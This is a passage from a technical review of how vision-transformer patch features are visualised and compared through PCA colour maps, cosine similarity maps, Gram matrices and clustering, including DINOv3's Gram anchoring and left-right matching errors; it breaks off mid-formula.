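The simplest option is to fit PCA separately to each image. Each image then gets the components that suit it best, which usually gives the strongest contrast. But the colours can't be compared between images, so green may mark a dog's head in one map and a car's wheels in the next. *ReCoCo* (Gutiérrez, Zadtootaghaj and colleagues, 2026) fits PCA separately for each image and each model.

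A joint fit applies PCA to the stacked patches of several images, so that equal colours mean equal scores on the same components. In *LocaLeJEPA*, Tandon, Borgi and colleagues (2026) fitted PCA jointly to five photographs of golden retrievers for each of their models. Their vision transformers produce 256 patches per image, so each of those fits used 1,280 patch vectors. They did not mask the background, and they enlarged the maps without smoothing, which leaves the individual patches visible.

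A joint fit depends strongly on which images it includes. In five photographs of golden retrievers, the differences between head, legs and grass are likely to dominate. If three of the photographs showed streets instead, much of the variance would lie between dogs and streets, and the first component might colour each photograph almost uniformly. Differences in lighting or style can have the same effect. Larger images contribute more patches and so pull the components towards their own content, unless the researcher samples an equal number of patches from each image.

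The images must also share the same colour limits. Suppose scores on the first component run from −4 to 4 in one image and from 0 to 4 in another. A patch with a score of 2 gets a red value of 0.75 if the first image sets the limits and 0.5 if the second does. Scaling each image by its own minimum and maximum therefore makes colours incomparable across images, even when the PCA is fitted jointly.

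The third option is to use a fixed basis by fitting the PCA once on a reference set, saving the mean, components and colour limits, and applying them to every new image. This suits video, where separate fits would make the colours flicker from frame to frame. But a fixed basis can miss variation that was absent from the reference set. If the six-patch example had a fourth channel that was constant in the reference set, a new patch at (0, 0, 0, 5) would score zero on all three components. It would appear in the same neutral grey as an average patch, even though it is farther from the average than any of the original six.

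Ryo (2026), in *vividRGB*, used a shared basis to study how DINOv3's features change when it processes an image in small pieces. The method cuts an ecological photograph into overlapping crops, enlarges each one, runs the frozen backbone on it and blends the resulting features into one map. For each photograph, Ryo fitted one mean and one set of components to equal samples of the whole-image and crop features. The backbone's weights were also the same, so a difference in colour between two maps of a photograph reflects a difference in the features.

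The maps from whole images blurred grassland plants and fungal threads, while those from crops 5% or 10% as wide as the image's shorter side showed individual leaves and threads. But extraction took 176 seconds per image with the 5% crops, compared with 0.3 seconds for the whole image.

To check this impression, Ryo clustered the features and compared the cluster boundaries with strong brightness edges in 50 photographs. The F1 score, which combines the share of predicted boundaries that are correct with the share of true edges found, rose from 0.05 for whole images to 0.47 for 5% crops, but clustering the raw pixel colours scored 0.66. Cropping clearly brings the features closer to the visible edges, but because raw pixels score higher, the test provides little evidence about whether the features represent plants or threads as objects.

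In general, the colours of two patches are comparable if their vectors come from the same backbone, layer and facet, are normalised the same way, and are converted to colours with the same mean, components and colour limits.

Two independently trained backbones do not meet this condition, because their channels have no common meaning and often differ in number. Tandon and colleagues, who compare a transformer with 384 channels and a convolutional network with 512, caution that colours are comparable across images within a model but not across models. Readers can still compare the layout: where the boundaries lie, how noisy the regions are, and whether the same parts share a colour within each model's maps.

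### Eight signs and six colour orders

The sign ambiguity affects colours as well as masks. Flipping the first component in the six-patch example turns the light red patch teal and the teal patch light red. With three components there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of signs. The first component doesn't have to map to red either, and there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to assign three components to three colour channels. One fit therefore has 8 × 6 = 48 equally correct colourings.

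When Siméoni and colleagues compared DINOv3 with SigLIP 2, the spatial version of Perception Encoder and DINOv2 with registers, they tried all 48 combinations of component signs and colour assignments and showed the "visually most compelling one". They judged the DINOv3 maps sharper, less noisy and more semantically coherent than the others.

This selection has a limited effect because a flip or a swap changes the colours of all patches in the same way, preserving the total difference in red, green and blue between any two patches. Neither can create a boundary that is missing from the scores or smooth out a noisy region.

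The assignment of components to colour channels can, however, change how noticeable a boundary is. On a standard display, green accounts for roughly 72% of the brightness of white, red for 21% and blue for 7%, so a component that separates the object from the background is much more visible in green than in blue. If the six-patch example used green for the third component, the most visible difference in brightness would come from a component with 7.1% of the variance. Choosing the most compelling version is therefore likely to favour colourings in which the object stands out. A fair comparison needs either the same search for every backbone or a fixed rule for assigning colours.

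Model size is a bigger concern in the DINOv3 comparison. The DINOv3 model is several times larger than the DINOv2 one, so even a clear difference between their maps does not show which part of the training caused it.

Two papers from 2026 use rules to choose each component's sign instead of choosing it by eye. Tandon and colleagues flip a component if its entry with the largest absolute value is negative. This makes the result reproducible without anyone looking at the picture. However, the rule is unstable when two entries of opposite sign are almost equally large. If they are 0.31 and −0.30 in one fit and 0.30 and −0.31 in the next, the rule flips the second component and the colours change, even though the fits are nearly identical. The rule also does not identify which end of the component corresponds to the object, since the largest entry only indicates a feature channel.

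Gutiérrez and colleagues instead match the components of two models, ReCoCo and iBOT. The ReCoCo training method adds a loss to iBOT, an earlier self-distilled model, and its main versions start from iBOT's released weights. For each image, they fit a separate PCA to each model, then order and sign ReCoCo's components to match iBOT's. One way to match components is to correlate the two models' scores over the same patches and pick the colouring with the highest agreement out of the 48.

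Matching removes arbitrary colour differences between the maps, which makes the real differences easier to see. Here, ReCoCo's colours follow the outlines of objects more closely than iBOT's. The matched components are still different directions in two feature spaces, so the same shade of green in both maps does not prove that the models represent the patch in the same way. Many of the images also favour ReCoCo, because the Pascal VOC photographs in the figure are ones on which it improves most over iBOT.

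The 48 colourings do not cover every case. If two components explain almost the same share of the variance, a small change in the data can rotate them within their common plane. If (±2, 0, 0) replaces (±3, 0, 0) in the six-patch example, the first two components each carry 8/18 = 44.4% of the variance. The original axes and the two diagonals between them are then equally correct answers. With the axes, the patch at (2, 0, 0) has the colour (1, 0.5, 0.5), a light red. With one choice of diagonals, it becomes (1, 0, 0.5), a strong pink. No flip or swap converts one colouring into the other, so matching components by order and sign cannot fix the difference. When two explained variances are close, the corresponding colours may not be stable.

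### Clipping the extremes

When each channel is stretched from its lowest to its highest score, the two patches with those scores set the scale for all the others. Suppose 255 of an image's 256 patches have scores between −1 and 1 on the first component, and one has a score of 20. After scaling, the 255 ordinary patches have red values between 0 and 2/21, less than a tenth of the range, so the map looks almost flat in that channel.

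*Visualizing ViT Patch Features with PCA*, a tutorial from the software company Lightly, avoids this with percentile clipping. It maps the 1st percentile of each channel to 0 and the 99th to 1, and clips values beyond these limits to 0 or 1. In the example, the limits fall close to −1 and 1, so the ordinary patches again span nearly the full colour range. The outlying patch is clipped to 1 and looks the same as an ordinary patch with a score of 1.

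Clipping therefore improves the map by hiding extreme values in the projected features. On the tutorial's 48 × 48 grid for a model with 16-pixel patches, it saturates about 23 patches at each end of each channel. If those patches are high-norm tokens, the clipped map can look normal even though the features are flawed. A check of a new backbone should therefore include an unclipped map as well.

The method works only while outlying patches make up less than about 1% of the total. With three outliers among 256 patches, standard interpolation puts the 99th percentile at about 9.6, and the ordinary patches again span only a fifth of the range. Tighter limits, such as the 2nd and 98th percentiles, tolerate more outliers but saturate more of the ordinary patches.

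Clipping happens after the PCA is fitted, so it cannot correct the components. A single patch at a distance of 20 contributes 400 to the sum of squares, whereas 255 patches spread evenly between −1 and 1 contribute about 85 in total. One component can therefore mostly represent the outlier, and no choice of colour limits will recover the structure that component displaced. Removing such patches before the fit prevents this.

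When several maps share a basis, they should also share percentile limits. For a grassland photograph, Ryo pooled equal samples of scores from the three displayed versions and took the 2nd and 98th percentiles of the pool. With these shared limits, a version whose features vary less correctly looks duller, whereas separate limits would stretch it to the same contrast as the others.

In its comparisons, Lightly fits PCA to each backbone separately and, like Tandon and colleagues, warns against comparing colours between panels. One of these comparisons also has the unequal grids discussed in the previous section, with 48 × 48 cells for DINOv3 and 54 × 54 for DINOv2.

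Some authors, including Gutiérrez and colleagues for their Pascal VOC images, whiten the scores by dividing each component by its standard deviation. This gives all three components the same variance, so a component with 7% of the original variance counts as much as one with 64%. Whitening only affects the picture when all the channels share one scale, because scaling each channel to its own range cancels any constant factor.

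### Other ways to get three numbers

PCA is popular for these maps because it is fast, gives the same components each time (up to sign) and reports how much of the features' variance those components capture. Other methods lack some of these advantages but show the features in a different way.

Varimax rotates a set of components without losing information, so that each depends strongly on a few channels and weakly on the rest, which can make it easier to interpret. Ryo rotates 16 components and colours the map with the first three rotated ones. The 16 together still carry the same variance, but the three displayed may no longer be the directions with the largest variance. Rotating only the first three components would preserve their total variance and change only the colours.

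t-SNE and UMAP drop the requirement that each colour channel be a straight direction in feature space. They place the patches in a space of two or three dimensions so that patches with similar vectors end up close together, and three-dimensional coordinates can serve as colours in the usual way. This can separate groups that overlap in the first three principal components. However, the distances between well-separated groups mean little, and neither method has an equivalent of explained variance. The result also depends on the random start and on a setting for how many neighbours count as close. Standard t-SNE has no formula for placing a patch from a new image, so it cannot provide a fixed basis for later images. UMAP can place new patches approximately.

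Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates the feature matrix X as a product WH of two matrices with no negative entries. Each row of H is a pattern across the channels, and each row of W gives the amount of each pattern in one patch. The patterns cannot cancel each other, so if three of them are shown as red, green and blue, a black patch contains none of them and a bright red patch contains a lot of the first. This makes the colours easier to read than those of a PCA map, where a score of zero means average.

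Non-negative matrix factorisation needs non-negative input, but transformer features have both positive and negative values. The user has to either set the negative values to zero, which discards information, or shift all the channels upwards, which changes the patterns. The patterns also depend on how many the user requests. Going from three patterns to four can change the original three, whereas the first three principal components stay the same however many the software computes.

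## Mapping similarity to a seed patch

A similarity map shades each patch of an image by how closely its feature vector points in the same direction as that of a seed patch chosen by the user. It uses every channel of the features, whereas a PCA map omits everything outside three components. However, it shows only how patches compare with the seed, so it doesn't give the view of the whole image that a PCA map does.

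### From a seed to a heat map

Mallak, Aasi and colleagues (2026), in *See Less, Drive Better*, write out the usual recipe. For a seed patch i with feature vector fᵢ, compute the cosine similarity to every patch j,

sⱼ = fᵢ·fⱼ / (‖fᵢ‖ ‖fⱼ‖),

then reshape the values to the patch grid, enlarge the grid to the size of the image and lay it over the photograph as a heat map. The value is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The lengths of the vectors have no effect. For the 224-pixel example photograph, one seed gives 256 values on a 16 × 16 grid. If the code divides every vector by its length beforehand, each new map takes a single multiplication of a matrix by a vector, which is fast enough to redraw the map as the user moves the cursor over the image.

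The choice of seed strongly affects the map. Suppose the seed lies on the outline of a dog, and its vector is the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for dog and one for grass. Its cosine similarity to each is 0.71, so the map highlights the dog and the grass equally. A seed well inside the dog avoids this. Researchers can also try many seeds and publish only the most attractive map, which makes any backbone look better. Comparisons are fairer when the seeds follow a fixed rule, such as a regular grid or the centre of each annotated object, and every backbone gets the same seeds.

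A map from one seed also misses most of the structure, because it doesn't show how similar the other patches are to each other. If two patches each have a similarity of 0.5 to the seed, both are 60 degrees away from it, and their similarity to each other can be anything from −0.5 to 1. They may belong to the same object or to different ones. Siméoni and colleagues therefore show maps for several seeds in one 4,096-pixel image, and Mallak and colleagues show a map for every patch in a 16 × 16 grid.

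The colour scale can mislead, as it can in PCA maps. If similarities run from 0.85 to 0.95 for one backbone and from 0.1 to 0.9 for another, fitting the colour scale to each map's own range gives both maps the same contrast. A fixed scale, such as 0 to 1, shows that the first backbone's features barely distinguish the patches. A per-image scale is still useful for finding faint structure, but its colour bar needs to show the values. The seed's similarity to itself is always 1, so it is best to exclude the seed when setting the limits of a per-image scale.

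### A seed in one image and a map over another

The same formula works across images. Comparing fᵢ from a photograph of one dog with every patch in a photograph of another gives a map of where the second image resembles the seed. As with a joint PCA fit, both images must go through the same backbone with the same settings. Choosing the highest point on the map as the seed's match is a method for semantic correspondence, the task of finding the same part on different objects of the same kind.

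In a map across images, no patch is guaranteed a similarity of 1, and the map still has a highest point when the second image contains no dog. The height of that peak and its lead over the next one are therefore more informative than its position alone. Another check is to use the matched patch as a seed and see whether its best match in the first image is near the original seed.

Some methods use a whole object as the seed. Mantha, Chacko and colleagues (2026), in *REBASE*, start from a reference image with a mask and average the similarity over all the patches that the mask touches:

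S(q) = Σₚ mₚ cos(fₚ, g_q) / Σₚ mₚ,

where mₚ is the fraction of reference patch p inside the mask and g_q is the vector of patch q in the other image. Because each cosine is a dot product of unit vectors, the sum equals the dot product of g_q's unit vector with the average unit vector of the object. The map is therefore a single-seed map after all, apart from a constant factor, with an average patch as its seed. That makes it less sensitive to one badly chosen patch, but an average of head, legs and tail may resemble none of them closely.

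### What a shared offset does

Cosine similarity measures the angle between vectors from the origin, and patch vectors often lie far from the origin in a common direction. For example, two patches with features (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a dot product of 100 − 1 = 99 and squared lengths of 101, so their cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1.

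More generally, suppose every patch vector is the sum of the same offset of length m and an individual part of length u, and that all these parts are perpendicular to the offset and to each other. The individual parts then have nothing in common, yet the cosine similarity between any two patches is

m² / (m² + u²).

The similarity is 0.5 when the offset is as long as the individual part, and 0.9 when the offset is three times as long. In the earlier example, the outlier channel's constant value of 100 is an offset of this kind, confined to one channel.

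Centring removes the offset, which helps when a map is bright nearly everywhere and the interesting differences occupy a narrow band at the top of the scale. But a high value then means that the patch and the seed differ from the average patch in the same direction, rather than that their original vectors point almost the same way. The dot products of the seed's centred vector with all the centred vectors, including its own, add up to zero. Some patches must therefore have negative values, even in a photograph of a plain wall, so a negative value is not evidence of opposite content. With only two patches, the centred similarity between them is always −1, because two points lie on opposite sides of their mean.

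The mean also depends on what fills the image. Suppose 90% of the patches show a dog and lie near (10, 1), while the rest show grass and lie near (10, −1). The mean is (10, 0.8), so a dog patch becomes roughly (0, 0.2) after centring. If the features also vary randomly by about 0.3 in each channel, the direction of most dog patches depends mainly on that variation, and their similarities to each other become erratic. Using the mean of a large reference set avoids this problem. It is also safer for comparing patches across images, since subtracting a dog close-up's own mean would remove much of what makes its patches resemble a dog in another image.

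Mallak and colleagues drew similarity maps of driving scenes with BLIP-2, a model of images and text, and found that many patches far from the seed were highly similar to it. They take this as a sign of redundancy, meaning that attention has copied much of the same scene-wide information into every patch. But an offset would make the maps just as bright. Their table of correlations between patches does not rule out an offset, because a Pearson correlation subtracts each vector's average over its own channels, not the average patch. Their PCA result, that 17 of 64 components carry 90% of the variance, is better evidence of redundancy because PCA does subtract the average patch. Even so, two distant patches of road may be similar simply because both show road.

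Mantha and colleagues go further than centring. They point out that sheep tend to stand on grass in both the reference and the new image, which raises the similarity of patches that are not sheep. Their method collects the reference patches outside the mask, finds the s strongest directions among them by singular value decomposition and stores these as the columns of a matrix B. It then deletes those directions from both images:

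F̃ = F(I − BBᵀ).

They do not centre the background patches first, so if the patches share a large offset, the first deleted direction lies close to that offset. In the two-patch example, deleting the first axis leaves the same (0, 1) and (0, −1) as centring did. The complete system, which passes the map to the segmentation model SAM, beat other training-free methods on four of five benchmarks. It also chooses SAM's prompts in a new way, so the benchmark results alone do not show how much the cleaner map contributed. The deletion can also remove anything the object has in common with its background, such as the whiteness of a sheep in snow.

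### The general warning about cosine similarity

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024), by Steck and colleagues, raises a more basic objection, that the cosine similarity of learned vectors can be arbitrary because training can leave the scale of each channel undetermined. For example, a model might predict how much a user likes an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Multiplying the first channel of every item vector by 10 and dividing the first channel of every user vector by 10 leaves all the predictions unchanged. But two items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) move to (10, 1) and (10, −1), which raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.98.

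Vision transformers have similar freedom in how their channels are scaled. Attention depends on the dot product of a query with a key, so scaling a channel up in all the keys and down by the same factor in all the queries changes the similarity between keys but not the attention. The channels of the output vectors can also be rescaled, because a linear layer in the training head, which users later discard, can undo any change to the channel scales of the final layer norm.

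The maps of a released backbone can still be meaningful. Its weights are fixed, so it has one definite set of similarities, and whether they track anything useful can be tested. Siméoni and colleagues tested this on SPair-71k, the point-matching benchmark introduced earlier. DINOv3 got 58.7% of the matches right, DINOv2 56.1%, SigLIP 2 42.6% and the core Perception Encoder 23.1%. Cosine similarity evidently suits some backbones much better than others, so a dim or messy map from the core Perception Encoder may partly reflect a poor fit between its features and this measure.

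In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) compared the cosine similarity of words in BERT, a language model, with human judgements. They found that cosine understated the similarity of words that were frequent in the training data, even after controlling for words with several meanings. The result may not apply to common image textures such as sky or grass, but it is a reason not to read equal cosine values as equal resemblance.

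Other work offers more limited support for cosine similarity. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) apply independent component analysis, a method for finding statistically independent axes in the data. Each embedding then has large values on only a few axes, and the cosine similarity is a sum of per-axis contributions that a reader can inspect. Since this analysis normally centres and rescales the data first, it supports using cosine on the transformed vectors more than on the raw ones. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) uses anisotropy, the crowding of vectors around a common direction, to check whether cosine is reliable for a given text encoder. A rough equivalent for a vision backbone is to average the cosine similarity over random pairs of patches from unrelated photographs.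 An average near 0.9 would point to a large offset, and an average near zero would make one unlikely.

### The Gram matrix: every seed at once

Let X̂ be the matrix with one unit-length patch vector in each row. The Gram matrix

G = X̂X̂ᵀ

holds the cosine similarity of every pair of patches. Row i, reshaped to the grid, is the similarity map for seed i, so the 256 × 256 matrix of the example photograph contains all 256 maps.

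Rotating the feature space changes every vector but not G, because rotation preserves lengths and angles. The size of G depends only on the number of patches, so a researcher can compare the Gram matrices of two backbones entry by entry even if they have different numbers of channels, provided the grids match. The backbones' PCA colours, however, have no common meaning. *One Layer Is Enough* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison to check a method that compresses DINOv2 features for image generation. Similar patches remained similar after compression, and cosine matching between images still paired parts such as one animal's head with another's.

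The link to PCA is exact if the vectors are centred and keep their lengths. With the decomposition X̃ = USVᵀ from the previous section,

X̃X̃ᵀ = US²Uᵀ, or for two patches, x̃ᵢ·x̃ⱼ = Σₖ zᵢₖzⱼₖ,

where zᵢₖ is the score of patch i on component k. A PCA map displays the first three terms of this sum, and a centred similarity map depends on all of them. Two patches can therefore share a colour and still be unlike. If their scores on the first four components are (1, 0, 0, 3) and (1, 0, 0, −3), with nothing beyond, their colours are identical but their cosine similarity is −0.8. An ordinary similarity map adds two further differences. It has no centring, so a shared offset dominates its Gram matrix, and it scales every vector to length one, so a patch near the average counts as much as an extreme one.

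### How similarity maps exposed a fault in DINOv3's training

The best-known diagnostic use of similarity maps was in the DINOv3 training run described at the start, in which classification kept improving while segmentation declined after about 200,000 iterations. Siméoni and colleagues measured both with linear probes, one classifying ImageNet photographs from the [CLS] token and the other segmenting Pascal VOC images from the patch tokens. Segmentation also declined in a smaller model, of the Giant size. The team had seen a milder form of the problem in DINOv2. The problem affects long training runs of models larger than the Large size.

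The falling score showed that something was wrong with the patch tokens but not what, so the team drew the similarity map of the same seed at successive checkpoints. The maps were smooth at 200,000 iterations, but by 600,000 they contained scattered false matches, and they stayed noisy from then on. The noise did not come from high-norm tokens, a known cause of damaged maps, since the model had registers and the lengths of its patch vectors remained stable.

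The cosine similarity between the [CLS] token and the patch tokens grew steadily during training, and segmentation was best while it was low, which suggested a cause. Siméoni and colleagues conclude that the image-level loss gradually dominates the patch-level one, so that patch tokens carry more information about the whole image and less about their own location. This could raise similarities between patches. By the offset formula, if the shared part of each vector grows from the length of the individual part to twice that length, the similarity of unrelated patches rises from 0.5 to 0.8. An equal offset everywhere would brighten the map evenly, so the scattered false matches imply that the global information spread unevenly, or that the patches' individual parts changed as well.

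The remedy, Gram anchoring, acts on the similarities directly. An early checkpoint with good dense features serves as the Gram teacher. With X_S for the unit-length patch vectors of the model in training and X_G for those of the Gram teacher, the added loss is

L_Gram = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²_F,

the sum of the squared differences between the two Gram matrices. If two patches have a similarity of 0.7 in the current model and 0.2 in the teacher, they add 0.5² = 0.25 to the loss twice, because each pair appears twice in the matrix. If the model merely rotates the teacher's feature space, the loss is zero. The features are free to keep improving as long as the pattern of similarities holds.

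For efficiency, the team switched this loss on only after a million iterations, when the damage was already severe. Dense scores improved markedly within the next 10,000 iterations. The team then replaced the Gram teacher every 10,000 iterations with the current main teacher, which is the running average of the model's weights. The patch-level loss also began to fall faster, while the image-level loss hardly changed, which fits the diagnosis that the two losses had been in conflict.

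The ablation varies the first Gram teacher. At the "double" input size, the teacher receives a larger image and its feature map is then shrunk to the normal grid.

| Gram teacher | Teacher's input size | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ADE20K mIoU (%) | Indoor depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.2 | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| 200,000 iterations | normal | 88.0 | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| 200,000 iterations | double | 88.0 | 55.7 | 0.281 |
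| 100,000 iterations | double | 87.9 | 55.7 | 0.284 |

Segmentation gained 5.4 points, while classification lost 0.2. Using a teacher from a million iterations made the results worse, as one would expect if its similarities were the problem. This experiment is much stronger evidence than the noisy maps, which could have been a harmless side effect of any of the many things that change between 200,000 and 600,000 iterations. Here the team changed the similarities directly, and both segmentation and depth recovered. However, restoring the early checkpoint's similarities accounts for only part of the gain; the rest came from using larger teacher images.

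The team also needed Gram anchoring when they later trained the model on larger images, because dense scores dropped significantly without it. The smaller DINOv3 models, which learn from the finished 7-billion-parameter model, did not have this problem and did not need Gram anchoring.

### When a wide match is good

High similarity far from the seed was a defect in the DINOv3 maps, but it can also be the aim. Gutiérrez and colleagues compare similarity maps from iBOT and their own ReCoCo. High values stay close to the seed with iBOT, while with ReCoCo they cover the whole object and extend to other objects of the same class in the image.

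The wider maps go with better segmentation. On Pascal VOC, a linear probe scored 58.0% mIoU for the Small iBOT model and 68.8% for ReCoCo. But the share of correct matches on SPair-71k fell from 29.6% to 26.7%. Extra training alone did not cause the drop, since iBOT still scored 29.2% after the same number of additional epochs. Gutiérrez and colleagues explain that ReCoCo makes the patches within an object more alike, which makes it easier to separate a dog from a cat but harder to tell the dog's ear from its paw.

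### Left and right

A backbone that finds the right kind of part often picks the wrong instance of it. A seed on a cat's left front paw may show high similarity to all four paws of another cat, with the peak on the right front one. *Telling Left from Right* (Zhang, Herrmann et al., 2023) measures how common this ambiguity is. It groups the marked points of each category by part, so a cat's four paws form one group and its ears another. A match counts as geometry-aware if the target image shows at least one other point from the same group, so that recognising the part is not enough. Such cases make up 59.6% of the point pairs in SPair-71k and occur in 82.4% of its image pairs. Methods not trained on matches scored around 20 percentage points lower on these cases than on the standard set, and supervised methods about 10 lower. Accuracy on these cases also depended more on how much the object's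 orientation differed between the two photographs.

To see whether the features contain the animal's orientation at all, Zhang and colleagues labelled 100 photographs of cats as facing left, right, front or back. They compared each photograph with template images of the four poses. For every patch of the cat, they found the most similar patch in a template and added up the distances; the template with the smallest total gave the predicted pose. They ran the test on DINOv2, on the image generator Stable Diffusion, and on the two sets of features together:

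| Features | Left or right (%) | Front or back (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
| Stable Diffusion | 95.7 | 96.8 |
| Both | 98.6 | 100.0 |

Guessing would give 50% in either column, so DINOv2 barely distinguished left from right. The contrast makes sense, because a cat seen from behind has no visible face, and its patches look different from those of a cat seen from the front. Cats facing left and right show the same parts in mirror image, so only features that record the side or direction of a part can separate them.

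To address this without training, Zhang and colleagues flip and rotate the source image, then use the version with the smallest total distance to the target for matching. With a small network trained on annotated matches, their methods reached 85.6% on SPair-71k, 11 points above the previous best. Without training on matches, they reached 65.4%, a gain of 5.5 points.

*When Position Favors the Wrong Part* (Wang, 2026) shows that the problem persists. Left-right swaps account for 32.0% of DINOv2's matching errors on SPair-71k, and for 25.9% of the errors of MARCO, a matcher that adapts DINOv2 with small trained modules. Wang then made the task easier by giving the model the two candidate points, such as both eyes, and checking which was more similar to the seed.

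To isolate the information about left and right, Wang ran the backbone on each image and its mirror image, and read out the vectors f and f̃ at the same point of the object. The even part, (f + f̃)/2, is the same for both images, so on average it can't distinguish left from right better than chance. Any information about left and right must therefore be in the odd part, (f − f̃)/2, which changes sign under reflection.

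The odd part of DINOv2 chose correctly in 70.7% of cases, barely better than the 70.3% scored by a rule that ignores the features and chooses the eye by its horizontal position within the object's bounding box. Wang therefore split the cases by whether the true part or its counterpart lay on the same side of the box as the seed. For the same target images and pairs of parts, DINOv2's accuracy was 86.7% when the true part was on the seed's side and 19.6% when its counterpart was. A score so far below 50% means that the odd part mostly followed position in the picture, a bias that also produces false matches at equal coordinates in other maps. MARCO's accuracy fell only from 95.3% to 86.2% between the same two groups.

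Part of MARCO's advantage comes from its learned upsampling head. In cases where position favoured the wrong part, the odd part of MARCO's features scored 34.1% on the original grid. It scored 88.8% after the head had processed the same features and Wang had averaged the result back to that grid. Plain interpolation made little difference, so the finer grid does not explain the gain. The head's input is the feature grid, not the photograph, so the original features probably already encoded which side the part was on, but in a form that cosine similarity did not bring out. A wrong peak on a similarity map is therefore poor evidence that the backbone does not encode the distinction.

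Better discrimination did not always improve the matches either. When Wang used the odd part to guide the supervised matcher by Zhang and colleagues, it corrected 330 matches but made 315 others wrong.

### Raw similarity and attention in diffusion models

A transformer already computes its own similarity between patches, in the attention scores qᵢ·kⱼ. These scores are a natural alternative to the cosine similarity of features. The warning by Steck and colleagues does not apply to them, because scaling the queries and inversely scaling the keys leaves the scores unchanged. Unlike a Gram matrix, the scores are not symmetric, so patch i may attend strongly to patch j even if j does not attend strongly to i.

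Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Image Diffusion Models Exhibit Emergent Temporal Propagation in Videos*, compared cosine similarity with attention in Stable Diffusion 2.1 by mapping the similarity of a point in one video frame to another frame. The cosine map of the raw features spread over the whole frame, including the background, while the attention map, averaged over heads, concentrated on the right object. They argue that features trained for generating images contain much that is irrelevant to what an object is, and that the learned query and key matrices filter it out.

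They also measured the difference by tracking objects. They start with an object's mask in the first frame, then give each patch of a later frame a weighted average of the earlier mask values, with the similarities as weights. They report that attention scored nearly twice as high as cosine similarity on the DAVIS 2017 videos, using a measure that averages mask overlap and outline accuracy.

That gap probably overstates the advantage of attention. The cosine baseline follows an earlier method, DIFT, which also uses raw diffusion features, yet DIFT itself scores 70.0 in the same paper's comparison with other methods. Attention scores 71.1 before Kim and colleagues add tuning for each video, and DINO scores 71.4 using cosine similarity between its own features. Cosine similarity can evidently work about as well as attention when the features suit it, so details such as the layer and the amount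 of noise in the input may explain much of the near-doubling.

Comparing the maps by eye also requires care, because attention maps pass through a softmax and cosine similarity maps don't. If two patches have attention scores of 8 and 5, the softmax gives the first about 20 times the weight of the second. Cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 differ by a factor of only 1.5 on the heat map. An attention map therefore tends to look more focused even if both measures rank the patches identically. Applying a softmax to the cosine similarities too, with its sharpness adjusted until the two maps have a similar spread, would show how much of the difference comes from the features.

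## Clustering patches into regions

With PCA maps and similarity maps, the reader has to judge by eye where one region ends and the next begins. Clustering sets the boundaries by giving every patch one of k labels, so a researcher can count the regions, measure them and compare them with hand-drawn masks. But the labels are cruder than the features, since patches in the same cluster may differ considerably and patches on either side of a boundary may be almost identical.

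### K-means on patch features

K-means, the most common method, looks for k centres that minimise the total squared distance from each patch vector xᵢ to the centre of its cluster:

J = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − m_c(i)‖²,

where c(i) is the cluster of patch i and m_c(i) is that cluster's centre. It works as follows:

1. Pick k starting centres, for example k random patches.
2. Assign every patch to the nearest centre.
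3. Move each centre to the average of its patches.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no patch changes cluster.

J never increases, so the procedure always stops, but it can stop at a poor solution. For example, suppose four patches with two channels each lie at (0, 0), (0, 1), (4, 0) and (4, 1). The best two clusters are the left pair and the right pair, with J = 4 × 0.5² = 1. But if the two left patches serve as starting centres, each right patch joins the left patch with the same second channel value. The centres move to (2, 0) and (2, 1) and stay there, with J = 4 × 2² = 16. To reduce this risk, people usually run k-means from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest J. Ryo used ten starts for each clustering of DINOv3 features.

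Normalisation matters because k-means depends on distances. Subtracting the same vector from every patch doesn't change the distances between patches, so the shared offset that brightens a cosine map has no effect on the clusters. Outlier dimensions can still dominate the distances, as they can dominate PCA, unless the researcher standardises the channels. The researcher can also scale every vector to length one. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so k-means then groups patches by cosine similarity, and the shared offset does affect the clusters.

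Cluster numbers, like PCA colours, are comparable between images only if a single fit includes all the images. The cluster centres then reflect differences that are common across the set, so a distinction that matters in only one photograph may disappear.

The number of clusters is the hardest choice. Ryo tried two automatic rules on features from the 5% crops of the 50 ecological photographs described earlier. The first used k-means and the silhouette score, which compares a patch's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. It gave an average of 3.6 clusters. The second fitted a Gaussian mixture, which models the clusters as overlapping bell-shaped clouds, and penalised each extra cluster. It gave an average of 11.1 clusters with the standard penalty, 5.3 with a penalty four times as strong, and 2.4 with one sixteen times as strong. Ryo settled on the fourfold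 penalty after looking at the maps. On features from whole images, the same penalty gave 12 clusters, the maximum allowed, in 92% of the photographs. The number of regions found in a scene may therefore reflect the selection rule more than the features.

### Cutting a graph of patches

K-means works best when each group forms a compact cloud around its centre. Spectral clustering can also find a group whose members are linked in a chain, such as the patches of a dog whose features change gradually from head to tail. It treats each patch as a node in a graph and connects each pair of patches i and j with an edge whose weight, Wᵢⱼ, is based on their similarity. The degree of a patch, dᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ, is the total weight of its edges. The graph's Laplacian is L = D − W, where W is the matrix of edge weights and D is the diagonal matrix of degrees.

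The Laplacian is useful because, for any set of numbers yᵢ assigned to the patches,

yᵀLy = ½ Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ)².

This is small when strongly connected patches have similar numbers. Giving every patch the same number makes it zero, but that doesn't divide the image. The eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue is the best alternative. Its values change mainly where the graph is weakly connected, so thresholding them splits the image there.

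The standard measure of a good split into groups A and B is the normalised cut:

Ncut(A, B) = cut(A, B)/vol(A) + cut(A, B)/vol(B),

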